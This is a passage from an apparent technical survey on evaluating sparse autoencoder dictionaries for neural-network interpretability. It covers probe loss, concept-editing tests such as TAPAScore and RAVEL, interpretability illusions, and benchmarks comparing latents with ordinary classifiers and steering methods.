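$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

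The name stands for targeted attribute perturbation alignment. If the "spotted" groups switch on in 60 per cent of pairs and the "plain" groups switch off in 50 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 1.1 out of 2. On synCOCO nothing is added, so the maximum is 1. The snow latent would not contribute to the score, because it stays on when the husky disappears from the yard.

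The test is reliable only if each edit changes only the target concept. If the generator also removed the snow when it removed a dog, a snow latent would wrongly pass as a dog latent. For synCOCO, people checked every pair and rejected 36 per cent of those an automatic classifier had approved. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs the classifier flagged. A later blind check of 150 unflagged pairs rejected about one in ten, so a similar share of bad edits probably remains in the set.

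### Better matching without a better response

Groups matched the labels better than single latents did, for every type of dictionary. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the procedure never adds a latent that lowers the group's F1 score. But the advantage remained after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of groups from an untrained dictionary, which fits the evidence on feature splitting. When they allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Grouping the latents with the best individual scores worked badly. With ten latents from a Matryoshka dictionary of width 2,048 on COCO, this method had a corrected score of 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the greedy groups.

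If matching a concept were a good measure of meaning it, dictionaries whose latents match concepts better should also respond better to the edits. With CLIP embeddings, whether they did depended on the type of dictionary and on the pictures.

| Type | Matching on birds as width grows | Response to bird edits | Response to object removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises to a peak at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at larger widths |
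| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls at larger widths |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| JumpReLU | Rises after a dip at 256 | Roughly level for groups | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK result on birds is the clearest reason not to assume that a latent means the concept it predicts. As the dictionary widened, its agreement with the annotations improved, even after the correction for chance, but its latents responded less to the attributes themselves. One possible explanation is that the wider dictionaries developed latents for particular species. A latent for cardinals would predict a red breast very well in ordinary photographs, but it might stay active when an editor repaints the bird's breast. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

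They also computed the correlation between matching and response across dictionaries. On synCUB it was positive for every matching method, and highest for groups chosen by $F_{0.5}$. On synCOCO it was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents, which are what a probe loss evaluates. This means that on synCOCO, in dictionaries where single latents matched the object labels better, those latents tended to respond less when the object disappeared.

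Neither sign is strong evidence, because four types at six widths make only 24 configurations per collection, and neighbouring widths of one type are hardly independent. The correlation is also between whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether the better-matched latents within one dictionary are more trustworthy. With DINOv2 embeddings, the decline at large widths was milder, and Matryoshka dictionaries responded best to the bird edits at the largest widths. The results show that matching can improve while the response gets worse, but they do not support a general law that width damages meaning.

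In a TopK dictionary of width 2,048, the four images that most strongly activated the best single latent for "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one had neither a visible ball nor that label. The latent seems to track the game, as the snow latent tracks the weather. In another case, the problem seems to be the label. A group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts, so it matched the colour but not its location. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how specific the description needs to be.

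A high response score could also come from latents that react to any edit. To check this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off. These groups switched in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. The researchers call this drift low, but 21 per cent is a lot for attributes that were supposed to stay the same, even allowing for imperfect edits. The drift cannot by itself produce a high TAPAScore, because changes in random directions cancel in the average, but it makes a single switch after an edit weak evidence about any one latent.

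Text seems to have a similar problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of passages in controlled ways and compared which latents were active before and after. How much the set of active latents changed did not correspond to how much the meaning changed as people understand it. Changing one concept therefore does not necessarily change one latent.

### Why an untrained dictionary fails here and a frozen one nearly passes

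Klotz and colleagues report that their matching score was clearly lower for an untrained dictionary, and that TAPAScore fell to almost zero. Three older measures they tried did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained dictionaries. Yet in the single-latent probing described in the last section, dictionaries with frozen random parts came close to trained ones. Neither group ran the other's test, so the difference can only be explained by comparing their designs.

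| | Klotz and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the control | The whole dictionary | The encoder, or all or most of the decoder |
| Training of the rest | None | 500 million tokens |
| Widths | 128 to 4,096 | 73,728 and 131,072 |
| Activations | One embedding per image | One vector per token |
| Score | F1 of on/off firings | Accuracy of a fitted probe |

The controls are probably the main difference. Training still teaches the frozen baselines which inputs their latents should fire on, at least by adjusting thresholds, while an untrained dictionary learns nothing. If the image embeddings it receives all share a large common component, the same few random latents may outcompete the others and fire on most images, and a latent that is nearly always on cannot match a rare attribute.

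The scoring methods widen the gap. A fitted probe can compensate for a latent that fires too often, whereas F1 is computed from the unadjusted firings. Baseline accuracy is 0.50 in a balanced task, but for an attribute present in one picture in twenty, the best expected F1 for an uninformative latent is about 0.10. This leaves more room for a trained dictionary to stand out.

Width probably matters less than it appears to. For random directions in a given space, increasing the number of candidates from 4,096 to 73,728 raises the expected best cosine similarity with a concept by only about 16 per cent.

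If this analysis is right, the matching score passed an easier test than the one the probing score failed. It shows that training a dictionary adds something. We don't know whether the score could distinguish a fully trained dictionary from one with a frozen encoder, but running the matching and the edits on frozen baselines would settle that. Comparisons by eye are even less decisive. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the images that activated latents in trained CLIP dictionaries with those that activated latents in wholly random ones. Some trained latents were clearly more coherent, but in two of the four layers many remained ambiguous.

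### Counterexamples in text

Researchers can add a cue to text without adding the concept it usually accompanies, or remove the cue and keep the concept, though they can't yet edit a concept like "reasoning" out of a passage. Ma and colleagues did both to test latents that appear to detect reasoning. They ranked latents by how much more strongly each fired on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Ranking by how well each latent separates the two kinds of text gave similar results, so a single-latent probe would favour mostly the same latents.

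They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of the latents fired measurably more, although the words added no reasoning to the text. These figures include small effects and are based on the strongest result among several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent of the latents showed a large effect.

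For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model proposed what each latent might be detecting and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern, such as "Let's break down". Others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. All 248 latents failed because they fired on the texts without reasoning and barely fired on the paraphrased reasoning.

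The test is severe because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few failures, so a latent that was right in the great majority of ordinary cases could still fail. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast, and acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents. The experiment does show that a latent for stock phrases can produce a large difference between labelled and unlabelled text, and that this was the usual outcome for reasoning, which is an abstract concept. A concrete label such as "French" may do much better.

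### Does the latent fire on new cases?

Even a latent that doesn't respond to misleading cues can fall short of its apparent meaning, because it can fail to fire on text much like the text that activates it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimates how often this happens. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on new text similar to the text that already activates it.

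In earlier tests, researchers usually wrote a description of the latent and then looked for texts that fitted it. If the latent didn't fire on those texts, either the latent or the description could be at fault. Tian and colleagues skip the description. They give a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires, ask for new passages that keep whatever the examples have in common, and count how many of ten new passages activate the latent.

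They applied this to a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they could test, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model could predict their firing well from a short description. Among these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

To test whether the new passages were simply poor examples, human judges read passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones. They called 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones. Most of the failures to activate were therefore real gaps in what the latents detect.

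The 82 latents are only 6 per cent of those with good descriptions, so among the latents tested, a good description usually went with reliable firing. But the researchers excluded almost four fifths of the latents they sampled because these fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The latents they tested may therefore be simpler than average.

Average sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, even after correcting for how often latents fire. Absorption would lower sensitivity in this way. The decline appeared in all seven types of dictionary tested, including Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to limit problems of this kind.

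However, a sensitivity test does not detect the husky problem. Someone who asked for new pictures resembling those that most activate the snow latent would get more pictures of huskies in snow, because the instruction is to keep whatever the examples share. The latent would fire on all of them and get a perfect score. The test looks for missed cases only among typical examples, so it does not catch the confounded latent's errors on untypical ones.

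### If interpretability is agreement with human concepts

One might object that this asks too much of the word "interpretable". Klotz and colleagues define it as agreement with human concepts. On that definition, a latent's success in predicting a label is part of being interpretable rather than indirect evidence of some further property, just as scoring goals is part of playing football well.

The objection is right that we don't need to show that the network computes with the latent, which is a separate claim. It also explains why probe loss belongs among the measures of interpretability, and why a dictionary with no latent close to any human concept would be disappointing however well it reconstructed the activations. And it makes the fourth premise much easier to defend when the annotated inputs are varied enough. If half of the huskies and half of the other subjects in the collection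 stood in snow, the snow latent's loss on "husky" would return to 0.693, while the latent that finds four huskies in five would still have a loss of 0.270, the lower of the two.

But agreeing with a concept takes more than agreeing with the annotations in one collection. The concept "husky" also covers huskies on beaches, whether or not anyone photographed them. The snow latent agrees with the "husky" annotations on 92.5 per cent of the 2,000 photographs, and two thirds of the 150 errors are huskies it misses. If agreement in this collection were enough, the latent would mean "snow" perfectly and also mean "husky" to a high degree. It would then stop meaning "husky" once somebody added enough summer photographs of huskies, although the network and the dictionary had not changed.

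A defender could accept this and say that interpretability is always relative to a collection. That is consistent, and it may be enough for sorting more photographs from the same archive. But people expect a description to hold outside the collection too. Someone who reads "husky latent" will wrongly predict that the latent turns off when the dog is removed from the picture.

The snow latent is perfectly interpretable, since the word "snow" describes it correctly every time. But its low loss on "husky" wrongly suggests that the dictionary contains a husky latent, and an average over labels counts the same latent as a success for both "snow" and "husky". A dictionary could thus be full of latents that people can describe and still score well on concepts it lacks. Klotz and colleagues evidently see this danger, since they keep their definition but add the edited pairs. The edits still test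 agreement with human concepts, but on pictures where the concept appears without its usual cues or the cues appear without the concept. An ordinary collection of photographs may contain few such pictures.

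## Does the model use the feature, and does the feature help anyone?

Suppose the sentiment latent passes all the tests so far, and so represents praise. The fifth premise adds that the model uses this latent in its computation, or that the latent helps people do something better than they could without it. Neither claim follows from what the latent means, and a low probe loss is weak evidence for both.

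### Information that nothing reads

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the layer passes on. This matrix must send at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. If favourable and hostile reviews differ along one of those dimensions, a probe on the neurons can predict sentiment without error, yet later layers receive none of that difference. Training may not remove the difference, because it adjusts weights according to their effect on the output.

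In less extreme cases, which are probably more common, the sentiment direction might reach later layers but have little influence on a given prediction, such as whether the reviewer will recommend the film. A probe can't detect this, because fitting it doesn't involve running the rest of the model. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers change its value, run the remaining layers, and see how the output changes.

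### Changing a latent and nothing else

A dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly, and this complicates the edit. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the dictionary misses. Researchers can encode $x$ as $z$, change one entry to obtain $z'$, and decode the result. If they put the decoded vector in place of $x$, they have changed the latent but also deleted $e$, and the output may change because of the deletion. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend an edit that puts the error back:

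$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z' + b_{\mathrm{pre}} + e = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z'-z).$$

If only one latent changes, this adds a multiple of that latent's decoder direction to $x$ and changes nothing else. If no latents change, it returns $x$ exactly.

Editing a latent changes the model's activations along that latent's decoder direction, which a single-latent probe doesn't use. In Chanin's shuffled dictionary, which performed as well as the original on probes, raising the sentiment latent would push the model along the direction of an unrelated latent. Two dictionaries can therefore have identical probe losses but very different effects on the model when their latents are edited.

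Even an edit that preserves the error needs controls. Any change of the same size might disturb the prediction, so researchers compare the edit with equally large changes in other directions. The edit might set the latent to a value it never takes on real inputs, so they can copy values from those inputs instead. It might also change predictions unrelated to sentiment, so they have to measure those as well.

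### The RAVEL test

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures the intended and unintended effects of changing a model's latents. For example, a language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", record the values of the latents that supposedly represent the continent, and impose those values while the model processes the Paris prompt. If they chose the right latents, the answer should become "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and "Japanese" would mean that the latents also affect the language.

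The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. An edit with no effect could score up to 50 per cent because it leaves the other attributes unchanged, so a score near 50 does not mean that the edits half worked.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents. To find the latents that predicted each attribute, they fitted a sparse linear classifier, and they then edited the latents to which it gave large weights. On cities and other entities held out from training, the dictionary scored 48.6 per cent. Replacing the whole activation vector scored 40.5 per cent, and the best method, which learns its directions by training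 on edits of this kind, scored 60.1 per cent.

The comparison disadvantaged the dictionary, because the edits did not restore its reconstruction error and the other methods had no such error. Selecting latents by prediction did not isolate the attributes well in this set-up, but a larger dictionary with error-preserving edits might do better. A good score would also need a control, because Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen dictionary did about as well as a trained one on a fact-editing test that was a version of RAVEL.

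### An edit that works by the wrong route

A successful edit can still mislead us about how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when a direction combines two parts. One part differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other part is dormant: it could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

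Lamsiyah and colleagues give a three-number example that can be adapted to film reviews. Suppose the activations are $(2,0,1)$ for a favourable review and $(0,0,0)$ for a hostile one, and later layers add the second and third numbers to get a recommendation score. The favourable review scores 1 and the hostile one scores 0. This difference comes entirely from the third number, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 for both reviews.

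Now take a latent whose encoder and decoder both use the direction

$$v=\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The latent's value is $\sqrt2$ on the favourable review and 0 on the hostile one, so it separates the two perfectly. Raising it to $\sqrt2$ on the hostile review changes the activations to $(1,1,0)$, and the recommendation score becomes 1, the same as for a favourable review. Setting it to 0 on the favourable review gives $(1,-1,1)$, and the score falls to 0. The latent passes the probe, and editing it changes the score in both directions, although it does not include the third number. The edit takes the difference between the reviews from the number that later layers ignore and writes it into the dormant one.

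Testing the two parts separately exposes the problem. Copying only the first number from the favourable review to the hostile one gives $(2,0,0)$, with a score of 0. Copying only the second changes nothing. Checking the length of the whole edit would not expose the problem, because it is 1.41, less than the distance of 2.24 between the two reviews. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the general point that an edit that copies one direction's value from another input can never be longer than the natural difference between the two inputs.

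Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched a feed-forward layer for a direction that seemed to represent the order of the names. Editing the activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8 per cent. Earlier research had also found that this layer contributed very little to the task.

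One could object that the model really has two variables with opposite effects, which normally cancel. The three-number example also fits this description if the axes are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a cancelling pair. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others argued that such edits can still have meaningful effects. Comparing an edit's effect with that of replacing the whole layer doesn't settle the matter either. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a second direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated by other experiments, also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its location.

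We don't know how often this happens with latents. Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction with an algorithm that searches for edits that change the output, and SAE training doesn't optimize for this. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one with the strongest effect is also searching for such edits. The best method in RAVEL is the same kind of algorithm as the one Makelov and colleagues used, so its high score doesn't prove that it found the variables the model uses. However, RAVEL edits the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions there than inside feed-forward layers.

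### A used latent that seems dispensable

Researchers can also make the opposite error and conclude that a model doesn't use a part that it does use. Suppose two parts of a model each detect praise, and the model predicts a recommendation if either does. Removing one part doesn't change the prediction, because the other is enough. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that other components can also start to contribute only after a researcher removes the usual one.

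Gurnee and colleagues' French neurons may be an example. Holding such a neuron at zero did far less damage in their largest model than in their smallest. The larger model might hardly use its French neuron, or it might have many others that serve the same function. Zeroing one neuron can't distinguish these possibilities, but zeroing several together might.

Feature splitting and absorption in dictionaries cause similar errors. If four latents divide a concept evenly, removing one affects only a quarter of the cases. If the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", removing it damages the model's representation of both the word and its first letter, so the edit seems less specific than it should. A small effect is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, and a large effect doesn't fully establish that the model normally uses it.

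### Do latents make better classifiers?

People can benefit from a latent whether or not the model uses it. The easiest benefit to test is prediction. Probe loss measures how well a latent predicts a property, but only compared with chance or with other latents. Someone who wants to detect the property can also train a classifier on the model's activations without the dictionary, so a low probe loss doesn't guarantee that the dictionary helps.

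Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, spam, ungrammatical sentences and the sport an athlete plays. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and public dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic classifier to their values at the last token of the text.

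The baselines were five kinds of classifier that used the same model's raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings of each. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

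The researchers expected dictionaries to lose some information, so they expected the baselines to do better when clean data was plentiful. They thought dictionaries had their best chance in harder conditions, where a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might be less likely to learn the wrong thing.

| Condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples |
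| Scarce data | Training examples, from 2 to 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | Share of positives, from 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped, from 0 to 50% |
| Distribution shift | Test inputs, for example translated into another language (8 tasks) |

In the first three conditions, they asked whether a practitioner would gain by adding dictionary classifiers to the available methods. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with the dictionary classifiers among the options and once without. They called this procedure the "quiver of arrows". Adding an option can lower the test AUC under this rule. For example, if a dictionary classifier scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while the best other method scores 0.90 on both, the practitioner picks the dictionary classifier and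 loses 0.02 in test AUC.

In the standard condition, the rule selected a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding the dictionary did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, although the rule selected a dictionary classifier for as many as 40 tasks.

Validation results are a poor guide when labels are noisy or test data is shifted, so the researchers directly compared one dictionary classifier with logistic regression on the activations. The dictionary classifier did worse in both conditions. One latent would have had an excellent probe loss on English text, where it identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

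The choice of dictionary made little difference. Dictionaries with more active latents gave better classifiers, but width hardly mattered. Among eight types of dictionary released between 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dictionaries also showed no overall advantage in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, though they did well on a few tasks.

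### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a classifier on the dictionary's last-token latents beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets. When they took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, this rose to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines still used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the dictionary's share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

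Jack Gallifant and others reported in 2025 that classifiers on latents beat those on activations, also with a baseline that used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not be the whole explanation, since the two groups also used different models, data and ways of selecting latents.

Latents also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on sentences such as "He will can go", which the annotators had marked as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. In another dataset, the best latent for telling AI-written text from human text responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers also found both faults using logistic regression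 on the activations, by looking at the examples on which it responded most strongly.

The dictionary kept one advantage. On the sentences whose labels appeared wrong, the single latent matched the language models' verdicts much more often than logistic regression did. A single latent has much less capacity to learn an annotator's mistakes than a classifier with thousands of weights.

The same inspection found a latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news topics. It apparently responded to text length, which differed between positive and negative examples. It would have counted as three successes in an average probe loss.

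Kantamneni and colleagues do not draw a general conclusion about dictionaries from their results, noting that even a classifier built on the model's true features might only slightly outperform ordinary ones. A dictionary's failure to beat a baseline is therefore weak evidence that its latents are wrong, but it does mean that a low probe loss is no reason to prefer a dictionary for detecting a known property.

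### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Another possible use is steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text expresses some concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with the same concepts, so its results show whether methods that do well at one also do well at the other. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, which should have favoured the dictionaries.

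The detection test included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each generated text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

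| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The two rows for latents are the most relevant to probe loss. Wu and colleagues first used the latent whose description named the concept. They then searched the dictionary for the latent that best separated 144 labelled examples, much as a single-latent probing test does. The search raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best detectors, yet they steered worse than either kind of latent. A direction that separates texts with the concept from texts without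 it need not make the model produce the concept.

Simple word counts detected the concepts almost as well as the selected latents did, so much of this detection task may depend on vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also concede that the published descriptions are often shallow, which accounts for part of the dictionaries' poor performance.

### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the dictionaries did badly because of how researchers had labelled and selected the latents. They matched latents of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, used a separate measure to discard latents likely to steer badly, and took the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each latent.

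On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Dropping the separate measure of steering ability made only a modest difference, so most of the success came from choosing latents that predicted the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, because correlation does not guarantee an effect. This result is the best evidence for the fifth premise, that latents which match a human label well often push the model towards what the label names.

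However, Jørgensen and Hansen's task was easier than AxBench's. Wu and colleagues fixed a list of concepts and needed a latent for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary matched best. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, which suggests that the labels were simpler, and the LoRA result came from the original concepts. Their experiment shows that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary can steer towards any concept a user asks for. In another 2026 comparison, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gurgurov and others found that directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 at controlling a model's output language and directions built from latents scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

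Jørgensen and Hansen also scored matches differently from a balanced probe loss. They used a version of F1 that recalculates precision as if only a chosen share $\pi_0$ of texts were positive:

$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR}+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}}.$$

TPR is the share of positives on which the latent fires, FNR is the share it misses, and FPR is the share of negatives on which it fires. They found that a very low $\pi_0$ helped greatly and settled on 0.001. At that value, latent A, which fires on half of the dogs and nothing else, scores 0.67. Latent B, which fires on every dog but also on half of the non-dogs, scores 0.004, even though its balanced probe loss is the same. For steering, it may matter more that a latent rarely fires when the concept is absent than that it always fires when the concept is present. This could partly explain why AxBench's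 search for good detectors did not find good steering latents.

### Are these the right tests?

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that dictionaries should be used for something other than detecting and producing known concepts. *Position* (2025) distinguishes tasks where a concept is the input, as in probing and steering, from tasks where it is the output. For example, an auditor might want to know which unsuspected properties bias a model, or a medical researcher which patterns in patients' notes predict an illness. Training a classifier doesn't work for these tasks because someone must first think of the property to classify.

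If this is right, people with a dictionary should discover more than people with other tools, or discover it faster, even where the dictionary performs worse at probing. The two faulty datasets offer some support. Researchers first found the faults using latents, and applied the baseline only afterwards, when they already knew what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues add that a dictionary can separate several cues, whereas one classifier yields only one direction. A fairer test would hide three misleading cues in a dataset and give it to two groups, one with a dictionary and one without. If the reply is right, the group with the dictionary should find more of the weaker cues. Such a result would give little support to probe loss, because measuring it requires a label before the search begins.

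Another objection is that dictionaries might have done better at a different layer, since Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20, where the baselines performed best. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse when validation data is used to choose a separate layer for each method. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In AxBench, the best-detecting latents scored 0.014 to 0.035 below the difference between class means at all four layers. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues reported results from each method's best layer, and the dictionary still did much worse than the methods trained on edits. Neither group tested this on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, so the objection remains open for those tasks.

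A third possibility is that a faithful dictionary follows the model's categories instead of ours. In RAVEL, none of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Llama2-7B may represent each pair jointly. If so, a dictionary with one latent for "country and language" would describe the model correctly but get a poor Iso score, and it might score worse than a less faithful dictionary on either label alone.

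This reply could excuse any failure unless it comes with predictions. If it is right, editing the joint latent should change country and language together in ordinary text, and when the model makes mistakes about a city, it should tend to get both wrong in matching ways. Latents that fit no human label should also predict the effects of edits better than latents chosen to fit one. Confirming these predictions would vindicate the dictionary but weaken the case for probe loss, because adjusting a dictionary to match human labels could make it a worse description of the model.

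## When comparing two dictionaries is safer than reading one score

Researchers usually compute probe losses to compare two dictionaries, such as an established design and a new one, and find out which is better. They seldom do it to certify a single dictionary. Many objections to reading a single score are weaker in a comparison, because the same fault affects both dictionaries.

### How a comparison removes errors

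Suppose that the probe loss of dictionary A is the sum of three parts,

$$L_A=q_A+s_A+\varepsilon_A,$$

where $q_A$ is the loss that an ideal test would give, $s_A$ is the systematic error from the labels and the procedure, and $\varepsilon_A$ is chance. For two dictionaries,

$$L_A-L_B=(q_A-q_B)+(s_A-s_B)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B).$$

Interpreting $L_A$ alone requires assuming that $s_A$ is small. Comparing two dictionaries requires only that $s_A$ and $s_B$ are nearly equal. This is easier to achieve, because both dictionaries can be tested with the same model, inputs, labels and probe. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take this view of their own scores, using them mainly to compare methods under identical conditions.

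The errors don't always cancel exactly, so a comparison can rank two dictionaries correctly but still give the wrong size for the difference between them. In the earlier example, where annotators marked an object in only half of the pictures that showed it, a perfect latent's loss rose from zero to 0.313, while an uninformative latent's loss would stay at 0.693. The perfect latent is still ahead, but the missing labels cut its lead from 0.693 to 0.380.

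Part of the chance error can cancel too. Some labels are hard for every dictionary, and this shared difficulty drops out if researchers subtract the two losses label by label. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two dictionaries' losses across labels. If each average has a standard error of 0.005, the difference has a standard error of 0.007 when $\rho$ is zero, but only 0.003 when $\rho$ is 0.8.

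### Differences that remain under the same procedure

The same procedure can still favour one dictionary over another. For instance, a wider dictionary has more chances to produce a match by chance alone. Two dictionaries of equal nominal width can also differ if one has more dead latents, which never fire and so can't match anything.

Dictionaries with nearly the same probing score can differ greatly in L0 and absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, trained on Gemma-2-2B with different sparsity penalties. Single-latent probing accuracy was between 0.796 and 0.808 for all six, so they would seem equivalent to someone who saw only those scores. But L0 ranged from 84 to 1,290, and the absorption score rose from 0.05 in the least sparse dictionary to 0.27 in the sparsest.

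Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can still differ in how finely they divide concepts. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for CLIP's image encoder, each with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. A ReLU dictionary had one latent that responded broadly to beer-related objects. A dictionary trained with their method, ConSDL, had five latents with similar directions, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The ReLU dictionary would probably do better on the label "beer", and the ConSDL dictionary on "bubbles".

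Reducing latents to on/off values can even reverse the ranking of two dictionaries. Suppose dictionary P contains the latent from the earlier example, which fires strongly on dogs and faintly on half of all other pictures. Its loss is near zero with graded values and 0.477 with on/off values. Dictionary Q has a latent that fires on 70 per cent of dog pictures and on nothing else, so its loss in a balanced sample is 0.351 either way. P therefore has the lower loss with graded values and Q with on/off values, even though each procedure applies the same rule to both dictionaries.

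Trying only 20 candidate latents can have a similar effect if the search includes the best latent in one dictionary but misses it in the other.

### High agreement between models, but high probe losses

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues provide the main case in which probe loss and another goal conflict. They aimed to align DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders with one another. For each image and its caption, their full method sums each latent's scores across the three encoders and allows only the 64 latents with the largest totals to be active. A cross-reconstruction loss also trains each model's latent values to rebuild the activations of the other two models.

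They compared this method with three variants. One let each model choose its own 64 latents, another left the cross-reconstruction loss out of training, and the third did both. They also tested USAE, a method that Harrish Thasarathan and others published in 2025. At each training step, USAE picks one model's encoder at random and uses its latents to rebuild every model's activations, but it doesn't force the models to activate the same latents.

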